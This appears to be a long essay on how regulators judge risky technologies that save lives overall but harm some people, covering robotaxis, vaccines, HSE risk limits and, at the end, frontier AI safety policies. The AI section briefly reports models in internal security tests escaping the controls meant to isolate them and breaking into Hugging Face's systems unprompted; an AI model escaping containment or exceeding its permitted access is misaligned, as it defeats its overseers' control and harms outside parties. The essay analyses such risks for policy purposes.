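| Expected deaths among others | 99 | 29.7 | 24 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 30 | 30 |

If risk falls for everyone, officials can tell the family of each of the 5 new victims that the technology was the safer choice for that person. That would be true even with 30 new victims, because how many of the victims are new doesn't affect anyone's risk beforehand.

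If the workers' risk rises, the technology may still save 75 people and kill 5 others. But each worker now faces an added risk of 500 in a million, while rejecting the technology would deny everyone else a reduction of only about 76 in a million. The workers have the strongest complaint, so judging the technology by each person's prospects rules it out. This method doesn't rule out every technology that makes some people worse off, however. If the workers' risk rose by only 50 in a million and everyone else's still fell by 76 in a million, the others would have the stronger complaint.

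This method ignores how many people gain. If there were ten times as many people outside the road crews, the technology would save 750 people and kill the same 5 workers, and the workers' complaint would still prevail. Frick concedes that a similar result goes too far. In his example, the money needed to rescue one trapped miner could instead cut the other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. If there were 100 other miners, he would rescue the trapped man, even though the safety work would be expected to save two lives. If there were 1,000, and the safety work would be expected to save 20 lives, he thinks contractualism needs to be supplemented with another principle, such as concern for the total loss of life. Rüger calls this ad hoc. He doubts that contractualism adds much if totals can overrule it whenever it gives the wrong answer.

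### Judging by outcomes instead

Judging by outcomes treats the two technologies in the table alike. People die whatever officials decide, so the strongest complaints on each side are equally serious, and Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break such ties. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of ambulances that break traffic rules. Suppose that letting them speed kills one person and making them obey the rules kills two. If officials ignored the numbers, the second of those two could complain that her life had made no difference to the decision. By the same reasoning, 75 deaths outweigh 5, though not all contractualists accept this way of breaking ties.

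The result changes if the benefit is only convenience, because a person who foreseeably dies has a stronger complaint than any passenger facing a slower journey, however many passengers there are. A robotaxi company could meet this standard by showing that its cars save lives, but not by showing that people enjoy the rides.

Rüger prefers a version of judging by outcomes because he thinks Frick makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weak. The villain will either shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25 boxes, where the cracking glass will disfigure the hostages and lower each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, Frick would save her.

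Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box:

- If the villain shoots at the weak box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62.
- If he shoots at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52.

Frick would have to accept letting the villain kill whoever is in the weak box to spare 25 people a fairly minor injury. Rüger can't see why this should depend on whether the glass is clear. Frick could reply that the choice was best for every hostage given the information available, but this won't satisfy anyone who thinks the hidden person's death matters as much as Zeta's.

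In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that judging by prospects fits many public-health decisions but may not fit all our moral intuitions. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) argues against the most popular versions of both approaches.

### Two vaccines and a pedestrian

Nobody could have predicted which infants RotaShield would injure. According to the National Academies committee's figures, the vaccine would have lowered an American infant's chance of dying of rotavirus or the vaccine itself from about 10 in a million to 5. Officials could therefore have told the parents of an injured infant that vaccination had been the safer choice for their own child. Judging by outcomes also favours the vaccine, because more infants would have died without it.

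Dengvaxia is a harder case because a blood test could identify most of the children it endangered, who had never had dengue. Where 80% of children had already had dengue, the vaccine would still lower an untested child's overall chance of severe illness. By Frick's reasoning, officials may vaccinate untested children if finding out more would cost too much. Once testing is affordable, they can no longer justify mass vaccination without testing to a child who has never had dengue.

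Rüger's objection matters in practice here. The same children would become ill whether or not anyone tested their blood. If a policy is acceptable only while nobody knows who will lose, officials have a reason not to find out. Frick's condition about cost reduces that danger, but officials still have to decide how much a test is worth.

A pedestrian who never chose to share the road with robotaxis, and never rides in one, is still safer if they replace human drivers who hit pedestrians more often. Waymo's record suggests that this is happening on surface streets in its cities. But if robotaxis add traffic to a quiet street, she may face more danger for other people's convenience.

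She would then resemble Jeb, an Amish farmer in an example Endörfer takes from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb gets no benefit from air travel, but he loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of such an injury, so about ten will be hurt. Air travel is acceptable if we judge it by people's prospects, because that tiny risk is a smaller burden than never being able to fly. But if we judge it by outcomes, it is unacceptable without compensation, because losing an arm is worse than giving up flying.

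### Consent and fair exchanges of risk

Requiring everyone's consent would not work because, as Hansson points out, one resident could then stop all driving in a town, while another could stop her from heating her house with coal. Asking what people would hypothetically agree to doesn't resolve the question either, because they may disagree about how to decide under uncertainty. Consent is more useful when one person can refuse without stopping everyone else. This is true of robotaxi passengers but not of pedestrians, who can't decline to have robotaxis on their streets.

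Hansson starts from a right not to be endangered by others and looks for conditions that override it. He tries five:

1. The total benefits outweigh the risk. This allows some people to endanger others purely for their own gain.
2. The person at risk gains more than she loses. This would prohibit most traffic, because a stranger's journey does her no good.
3. She gains from that particular risk, or from a system in which several people bear the same risk. This permits driving if she may drive too, but not exchanges of different risks, such as pollution from two factories whose neighbours each use the other's products.
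4. She gains from a wider social system of risk-taking. This permits those exchanges, but it would also let a protected upper class leave all the dangerous jobs to workers who were barely better off than outside society.
5. She gains from such a system, and the system is fair. Hansson provisionally accepts this one.

The net-safety argument is close to the first condition. Hansson objects to it with the example of a gas leak in a factory. The only available repairman would have a 90% chance of dying if he fixed the leak. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, or about ten expected deaths in total. Minimising expected deaths means sending in the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

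Under Hansson's final condition, pedestrians could accept robotaxis that make their own streets safer. Road workers whose risk had risen sixfold would have grounds to object, because occasional cheap rides would hardly be a fair share of the benefit. Keeping the cars away from their work zones would answer the objection, as California's freeway order does for freeway crews. But Hansson leaves open what makes a system fair, so a regulator can't determine from his condition how much added risk a worker should accept.

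Compensation can make an exchange fairer, but Endörfer argues that people who judge by prospects can't explain why the injured should receive it. Suppose $500,000 would compensate Jeb for losing his arm. A one in a million chance of receiving that sum is worth 50 cents, so someone indifferent to risk would be just as happy to get 50 cents in advance and nothing after an injury. For ten million people, either scheme has an expected cost of $5 million. An advance payment of a dollar would be a better deal than the chance of compensation. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb after he lost his arm that he would get nothing more than his dollar.

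One reply is that most people dislike risk and would prefer insurance. Endörfer answers that they would still accept a large enough payment in advance, and that dividing the extra cost among many payers might leave none of them with a strong complaint. If he is right, the case for no-fault compensation has to start from what happens to the injured rather than from their chances beforehand.

Money can't compensate for a death, so Endörfer's approach to fatal risks returns to comparing the deaths on each side. Compensation also doesn't make every act permissible. For example, firing at someone's legs would be wrong even if the shooter paid for the injury in full.

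### Disagreements over self-driving cars

Philosophers writing about self-driving cars often discuss how to program them for unavoidable crashes, but some of their disagreements also bear on deployment. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if that would put others at risk, even if it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, thinks a driver who must hit either one innocent person or three should steer towards the one.

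Kauppinen makes an exception when some of the people are responsible for the danger. In his example, three students race into the road in front of a truck, and the driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where a man is walking. Kauppinen would keep the truck on course. The students don't deserve to die, but it would be unfair to make an innocent man suffer for their recklessness. Lawlor's rule would also keep a self-driving truck on course, whoever was to blame.

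By similar reasoning, Kauppinen would program cars to put more of the risk on their users than on innocent outsiders. Lin sees an accident as bad luck that nobody has a right to avoid, whereas Kauppinen thinks it matters who created the risk, even if that person did nothing blameworthy. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) also suggests that the fair division of risk is probably quite different for pedestrians and cyclists than for people in cars.

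Human drivers can sometimes tell at a glance who caused a dangerous situation. Kauppinen considers the loss of this ability a reason to restrict self-driving cars where they mix with people, to be weighed against the lower overall risk. It seems a weak reason if the reduction in injuries is large, because drivers seldom have time to make such judgments. In the Cruise crash, the pedestrian landed in the car's path less than a second before it hit her.

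### Three complaints

After a failure, people often treat three complaints as one: that the technology harmed someone, that it moved risk onto them, and that a company or government deceived them or gave them no say. A lower average rate of harm can be only a partial answer to the first complaint.

The technology may kill someone who would have lived without it, even though it had lowered her risk along with everyone else's. Officials can tell her family that it was the safer choice for her too, and that rejecting it would have left more families bereaved. This is a good reason for having allowed the technology, but it doesn't settle who should support her children or excuse a company that could cheaply have fixed the fault that killed her.

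A road worker whose risk has risen can accept that fewer people are harmed overall and still object, because the benefit went to others. The size of that benefit matters, since few people would let thousands die to spare one worker a slight increase in risk. But a lower average risk isn't enough to justify making him bear a higher one. Officials would also need to show him that they couldn't remove the extra danger at a reasonable cost, and that he was getting a fair share of the benefits or adequate compensation.

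Deception can wrong people even if it doesn't injure them, and a better average outcome doesn't answer their complaint. Guidant's patients could object to its secrecy even if their own defibrillators never failed, and Filipino parents could object that nobody had told them about the experts' doubts, even if Dengvaxia protected their children.

Residents can object to having no say even when they haven't been deceived, because an honest company can still put self-driving cars on their street without asking them. Officials can't give every pedestrian a veto, but they can publish the crash records, hold hearings before they issue a permit, and explain what would make them withdraw it.

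## Approval tests already in use

Officials who approve dangerous technologies rarely have to choose between Frick's ethics and Rüger's, because a law or official guideline usually gives them a test. Five such tests cover cars, medicines and workplaces. The technology that cuts yearly deaths from 100 to 30, with 5 new victims among the 30, would pass some of these tests and might fail others, depending on facts the totals don't include.

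### Safer than human driving overall

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. A former constitutional judge led it, and its members included philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In its non-binding advice to the government, the commission (2017) concluded that licensing such cars is unjustifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". It also concluded that if they reduce risk overall, dangers that engineers can't remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

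A fall from 100 deaths to 30 is a positive risk balance if the figures are reliable. The commission treated such a balance as necessary but not sufficient for a licence. It also ruled that engineers may not program a car to offset one victim against another in an unavoidable crash.

The commission was willing to accept programming that reduces casualties, as long as it lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few people whom nobody can yet identify. Frick reasons similarly about prospects.

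To apply this idea to licensing, officials would need to know whose risk had changed. They could approve the technology if everyone's risk fell from 100 to 30 in a million, but not if the risk to night-time road workers rose to 600. Taken literally, "in equal measure" would also rule out a car that made passengers 80% safer and cyclists only 40% safer, even though nobody would be worse off.

### As safe as a careful and competent driver

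Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter benchmark. It requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The 100 deaths in the example include those caused by drunk and distracted drivers. If careful and competent drivers would have caused 40 deaths over the same distance, the technology, which causes 30, meets both aims. If they would have caused only 20, it misses the first aim even though it prevents 70 deaths a year. Rejecting it would not make every driver careful, so the 100 deaths a year would continue.

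*Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on draft principles, proposes no numerical target. No crash rate exists for careful drivers, and for some time British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results. Police crash data are unreliable in some regions, and crash totals become available only after ministers have authorised a vehicle.

Officials would instead check whether the vehicle behaves like a careful driver. The ten draft principles include obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks, anticipating hazards, responding safely to emergency services and staying within design limits. The government assumes that vehicles that behave this way will also be as safe as careful drivers. This assumption may not hold for software that handles every situation in the test but fails in an unfamiliar one. As a later check, the Act requires ministers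 to report each year on whether the vehicles are meeting both aims.

The draft also covers risk transfer, stating that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A sixfold increase for road workers would presumably be disproportionate, but the draft sets no threshold and seems to permit a small increase.

### No unreasonable risk

American companies don't need federal approval to sell a car. They certify for themselves that it meets federal standards, which mostly cover conventional safety features rather than how software drives. The main federal check on driving software comes later, through defect law.

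GovInfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, the official text of American transport law, defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents that result from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. If NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety-related defect, it notifies the manufacturer, which must then remedy the defect.

Philip Koopman and William Widen explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or design fault that it can link to a pattern of losses. The agency has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risk.

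This approach made sense when every car had a human driver. Most crashes depended on the driver, so a model's overall crash rate was weak evidence about faults in the car. The usual remedy is also to repair the fault, so the natural comparison is with the same car without it. A manufacturer can't excuse faulty steering by showing that its brakes save lives, because its customers could have both good brakes and good steering.

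A pattern of failures can be enough to show a defect even if nobody has found the technical cause. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect from the record of failures alone. Koopman and Widen describe a recall that followed at least 14 crashes between partly automated cars and emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. The crashes had a common theme but no single fault that engineers could reproduce. In another case, the manufacturer had programmed its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

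A car can therefore be safer than human drivers and still face a recall, as Waymo's cars did over school buses. In the example, NHTSA would need to know what the 30 deaths had in common, but it would not need to count the 70 lives saved. If cars that misread traffic cones had killed all 5 new victims, the misreading would probably be a defect.

The approach might also fail to trigger a recall of a car that raised deaths from 100 to 130 through many unrelated mistakes, because those mistakes might show no pattern.

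### Benefits that outweigh the risks for patients

Before the riskiest medical devices go on sale, the FDA must weigh their probable health benefits against their probable risks for the intended patients, assuming the device is used as labeled. The company must supply scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials. Drug companies must also show in well-controlled studies that a drug works, and the FDA weighs that benefit against the drug's risks.

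If the 100-to-30 technology were a drug, the FDA would need to know how many patients the 100 deaths came from. If they came from 1,000 patients, a trial with about 200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If they came from a million people, as in the earlier road example, each group would need about 210,000 people for the same chance. Medical regulators can often demand proof before release because death or serious illness is common among the patients a drug is meant to help, but road deaths are too rare for that.

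The FDA can also approve a product for only some people. In 2019 it approved Dengvaxia only for children aged 9 to 16 who lived where dengue was endemic and had laboratory proof of a past infection. If the drug's 5 new victims belonged to a recognisable group, the agency could exclude that group and keep most of the benefit.

A company generally doesn't have to show that its drug is better than existing ones to get it approved. It may be able to test the drug against a placebo, although that would usually be unethical if another treatment already prevented deaths. A test designed for patients is also poorly suited to a technology that harms people who never use it, such as road workers hit by robotaxis.

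### British limits on tolerable risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses fixed limits. Its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides a person's yearly risk of death into three bands:

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances |
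| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The numbers are guidelines, but the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 ruling about a coal mine, an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

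HSE leaves most road traffic to other authorities, but its limits can be applied to the example. A hundred deaths a year among a million people is an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for the public. The technology lowers the risk to 30 in a million, which is tolerable only if the company has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. HSE would therefore need to know what further precautions the company could take and what they would cost.

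Suppose a change costing £15 million a year would save the 5 new victims each year, and officials value preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the change because the benefit is only £10 million a year. But the British duty would probably require it, because £15 million isn't grossly disproportionate to £10 million.

The road workers' risk of 600 in a million is below HSE's limit for workers but six times its limit for the public. HSE sets the higher limit for people who face a danger through their work. The road workers face the robotaxis while at work, but their employer doesn't run the vehicles, so officials would have to decide which limit applied.

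Fixed limits can also block a large improvement. A technology that cut the public's annual risk of death from 1,000 in a million to 200 in a million would prevent 800 deaths a year among a million people but still exceed the limit. Such limits are better suited to a new factory, where the alternative is no factory, than to a technology that replaces something more dangerous.

### Koopman and Widen's case against relying on the average

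Koopman and Widen argue that a car needs more than a better average record to be acceptably safe. One of their concerns is risk transfer. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. This is weak evidence of unfairness by itself, because the Tenderloin has some of the city's heaviest demand for emergency services.

Negligent driving is another concern. A robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire engine crossing with its siren and lights on, injuring a passenger. Road rules required the robotaxi to give way. A human driver who made that mistake couldn't avoid liability by pointing to years of careful driving.

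Robotaxis can also cause harm without crashing. A car that doesn't know what to do may stop, which lowers its crash risk but can block an ambulance. Nobody has shown definitively that any such incident in San Francisco hurt someone. But if a patient died because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death would not appear in the robotaxi's crash record.

The human baseline is uncertain. Companies usually compare robotaxis with human-driven cars, but some of their passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which is far safer than a car. Robotaxis could therefore be safer per mile than human drivers and still increase total deaths. If public transport lost enough passengers, it might also lose funding and cut services.

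The last two objections show that the usual count of harms is incomplete. A full count would include harm from delayed ambulances and harm to former bus passengers, and the cars might still do less harm overall than human drivers. The objections about risk transfer and negligence would still apply even if the count were perfect, because they concern who is harmed and whether the company should have prevented it. Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make all the same kinds of mistake, so regulators would also need to know how often people block ambulances or hit fire engines.

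### The cost of adding conditions

Every extra condition can delay a technology that saves lives. In the example, each year of delay leads to 70 more deaths. If a regulator insists on a change that would save the 5 new victims every year but takes a year to make, the technology would need 14 years of use before the change had saved as many lives as the delay lost.

The British government makes a similar argument in *Automated vehicles* against requiring cars to be better than careful and competent drivers. Nobody has defined a higher standard, it would go beyond planned international rules, and the government expects it would delay the safety benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence said that the careful-driver standard was unambitious for machines and might reduce public acceptance.

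The argument from delay is strong only if the benefit is well established. If the technology is as likely to add 70 deaths a year as to prevent 70, waiting causes no extra deaths on average, and tests during the wait could show whether it adds or prevents them. Some conditions also require little or no delay, since a company can share its crash data or keep its cars away from fires while the service is running.

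Koopman and Wagner propose close monitoring after release, partly to allow earlier deployment. Their proposal works only if the company reports problems honestly and the regulator can act on them quickly.

### California's combination of tests

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that combine several of these approaches. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages:

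1. The company tests its vehicles with a safety driver, for at least 50,000 miles in the case of ordinary cars.
2. It tests them without a driver for another 50,000 miles.
3. It applies for a permit to deploy them commercially.

Heavy trucks must cover 500,000 miles at each testing stage.

For cars, these distances show only basic competence. Human drivers would have about 0.4 injury crashes in 100,000 miles at the rate in Waymo's benchmark. A company with no injury crashes over that distance could rule out only rates above about 30 per million miles, eight times the human rate.

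Much therefore depends on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV may ask outside experts to help assess it. Federal safety self-assessments, by contrast, are voluntary, and companies have tended to submit only general descriptions.

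Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company seeking approval must satisfy the department through testing that its system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" would cover a car that drags someone whom another driver has knocked down. As Covington points out, the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV wide discretion.

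A permit covers only the conditions the DMV approved. A company operating ordinary cars must update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles to add a new type of road, add a new area or increase speed by more than 15 mph.

After release, companies must report crashes, stranded vehicles and, every quarter, the miles their cars drive. The DMV can therefore calculate crash rates without relying on figures a company chooses to publish. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, which gives the company two minutes to order its cars out. This partly addresses Koopman and Widen's objection about blocked emergency services.

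The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends or restricts a permit. It can act immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, if its driving system is under an open federal recall, or if deployment poses an "imminent hazard", a phrase Paoletto quotes from the Waymo order. It can also limit the number of cars and the hours, areas, roads and weather in which they drive.

The rule on open recalls connects California's permits to federal defect law. At the end of November 2026, Waymo still had no remedy for its recall over closed freeway lanes, so the DMV could apparently have suspended every recalled car in the state, including on city streets. It restricted freeway driving instead.

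California's approval test for autonomous vehicles doesn't mention human drivers. A company could cite a fall from 100 deaths to 30 in its safety case, but this wouldn't guarantee a permit. The Department of Motor Vehicles would also want to know how the remaining deaths happened and whether the company could limit the danger.

Liu and colleagues propose an independent assessment that would include the missing comparison. Testers would first check a car's basic skills in set situations, as in a human driving test, and then use the team's simulated traffic to estimate its overall crash rate. They would not need to know how the software works.

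The California Teamsters union has vowed to challenge the rules in court, and Covington reports that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

### How the five tests differ

| Test | Who chooses the comparator | Evidence before release | Evidence after release | Trigger for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German commission | The commission: human driving | Grounds to expect less harm | Official and company monitoring | None stated |
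| UK careful driver | Parliament: careful and competent drivers | Behaviour in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Yearly government assessment | The vehicle no longer drives safely or legally |
| US defect law | Nobody; in effect, the same car without the fault | The company certifies that it meets federal standards | Crash reports and investigations | A defect that creates an unreasonable risk (usually leads to repair) |
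| FDA approval | The company and the FDA: a placebo or another treatment | Clinical trials | Reports of harm and further studies | Risks that outweigh the benefits |
| British risk limits | HSE: fixed limits, then possible precautions | The employer's risk assessment | Inspections and accident reports | Danger of serious injury, or missing precautions |

If a company could choose its own comparison group, it could pick the drivers who make its record look best. The British draft limits that choice by requiring data from comparable places and from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. A drug trial limits it further because researchers assign real patients to the comparison group at random.

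The trigger for withdrawal matters just as much, because an overall record changes slowly. Waymo's published rates imply about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles. If a new fault caused 10 more, the reported reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%. A regulator who waited until Waymo's overall record was worse than that of human drivers would have to allow more than 800 extra injury crashes.

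Even someone who cares only about total harm therefore has reason to let a regulator act on a pattern of failures. But to justify banning every self-driving car, the regulator would need to compare them with human drivers, and American defect law does not include that comparison.

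## Approval standards for advanced AI

A regulator can compare a robotaxi with a human driver because both do the same job. But a general-purpose AI model may write software, answer medical questions and look for security flaws, and each use has a different comparator: a programmer, a doctor, a web search or nothing at all.

Adding up harms and benefits across all uses can hide a problem that the company could fix. Suppose a model saves 1,100 lives a year through medical advice and causes 100 deaths through bad replies to people in crisis, for a net gain of 1,000 lives. If the company could make the crisis replies safer without losing the medical benefit, the net gain doesn't justify the 100 deaths. The FDA avoids some of this difficulty by approving a device for a stated use. That is harder with a general model, because users can put it to other uses by rewording a request.

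### What an average record leaves out

Evidence about a model goes out of date quickly. Dengvaxia's added risk appeared about two years after the first dose. If a company replaced its model every three months, a harm that took as long to appear would be discovered eight versions later.

Developers can use some evidence from older models to assess newer ones. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues from experience with earlier models that newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). But the report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

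One flaw can also reach every user of a model at once. Here are two ways to lose an average of 100 lives a year:

- 10,000 separate products each have a 1% yearly chance of a fault that kills one person.
- One product has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that kills 10,000 people.

Officials would see about 100 deaths a year from the separate products and could soon measure the danger, but there is a 90% chance that the single product would kill nobody in its first ten years. A model with hundreds of millions of users is closer to the single product.

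Unlike an unsold car or an unused vaccine, an AI model can also do harm before its release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. An approval test at release would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

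### A catastrophe that ten good years would not reveal

Suppose a model saves 1,000 lives a year, but each year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 50 million people, perhaps by helping someone make a biological weapon. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate for any real model. Expected deaths from such a catastrophe are 50 million ÷ 10,000 = 5,000 a year, so the expected net loss is 4,000 lives a year.

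If a model saved 1,000 people a year but had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that killed 50 million, its record would almost certainly look excellent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.9999¹⁰, or about 99.9%, and by then the model would have saved 10,000 people. But if 10,000 worlds each used such a model for ten years, about ten of them would lose 50 million people each. Those 500 million deaths are five times the number of lives saved across all the worlds.

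| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Net effect on lives a year | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 49,000 lost | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 lost | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 | 950 saved | 99.999% |

The last column barely changes, so a regulator can't use ten years without a catastrophe to determine which row a model belongs in. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, by the method Kalra and Paddock used for cars. Showing that the risk was below the break-even point of 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000 years.

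A limit on each person's risk would also miss the danger. If the 5,000 expected deaths fell evenly on 8 billion people, each person's yearly risk would be about 0.6 in a million, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would class as broadly acceptable. Under HSE's separate guideline for large accidents, an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, a catastrophe that killed 50 million would have to happen less than once in 5 billion years. That limit is 100,000 times as strict as the break-even point, so it could block a model that would save many lives on balance.

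Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to treating AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how companies build and test their models. This is a fair objection to reading the table as a forecast, but it makes approval standards more important. Cutting the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 would prevent 2,500 expected deaths a year, more than the model's entire benefit.

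The death count cannot provide evidence about such a risk, but developers can test a model's capabilities, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and how it behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm.

### What current rules require

Laws and company policies mostly leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable:

| Rule | Who decides what risk is acceptable | If the risk is too high |
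|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company, in advance | The company must not proceed |
| California's SB 53 | The company, in a published framework | The company must do what its framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company, in a published framework | The company must do what its framework promises |
| OpenAI's framework | Company leaders, after internal advice | No release until leaders are satisfied with the safeguards |
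| Anthropic's policy | The chief executive and a safety officer | They may proceed if they judge that the benefits justify the risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A company governance body | No release until the body accepts the safety case |

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary EU code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Under the central commitment, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, companies specify their criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to go ahead, but the commitment doesn't mention benefits.

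CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must set measurable risk levels beforehand. This stops them from relaxing the standard when a finished model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, though they can still choose a lax standard at the start.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law applies to developers of the largest models, and the biggest of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It sets no maximum probability and requires no permit. A company could therefore release the model with the expected loss of 4,000 lives a year if its framework allowed this and the company described the risk honestly.

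New York came closer to an approval test. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the act close to California's law.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the first model to reach Critical. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step, and OpenAI required stronger safeguards for it. Under this framework, a dangerous ability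 requires more protection but doesn't automatically block release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes closest to the net-safety argument. It requires the company to explain in regular reports whether, and why, it believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified. This is more candid than implying that the remaining risk is negligible. But the policy gives no method for weighing benefits against risks, and Anthropic makes that judgment about models that earn it revenue. People who never use those models could die in a catastrophe, and they have no way to challenge the decision.

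Company policies can also change. Anthropic's first policy promised a pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The company replaced that promise in February 2026. GovAI also notes that such policies formed a foundation for California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. California lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law can enforce a company's current promises but doesn't prevent the company from weakening them.

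The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

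### Judging a model against its rivals

Some company policies let a developer consider the risks its competitors pose. Anthropic's reason is that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to argue that its models add relatively little to the danger that other AI systems already pose. The blogger thezvi paraphrases this excuse as "you should see the other guy" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

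Under the policy, Anthropic can make this argument only if it acknowledges when the absolute risk is high, compares its safeguards with competitors' and describes what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

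Whether a company can excuse its model's risks by pointing to its rivals' depends on the type of danger. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and a terrorist needs help from only one of them. Withdrawing one model wouldn't reduce the risk, because the terrorist could use another. Each company could truthfully claim that its own model added no risk, although the five together would have created all of it. Dealing with this requires a rule that binds all five companies rather than one that judges each separately.

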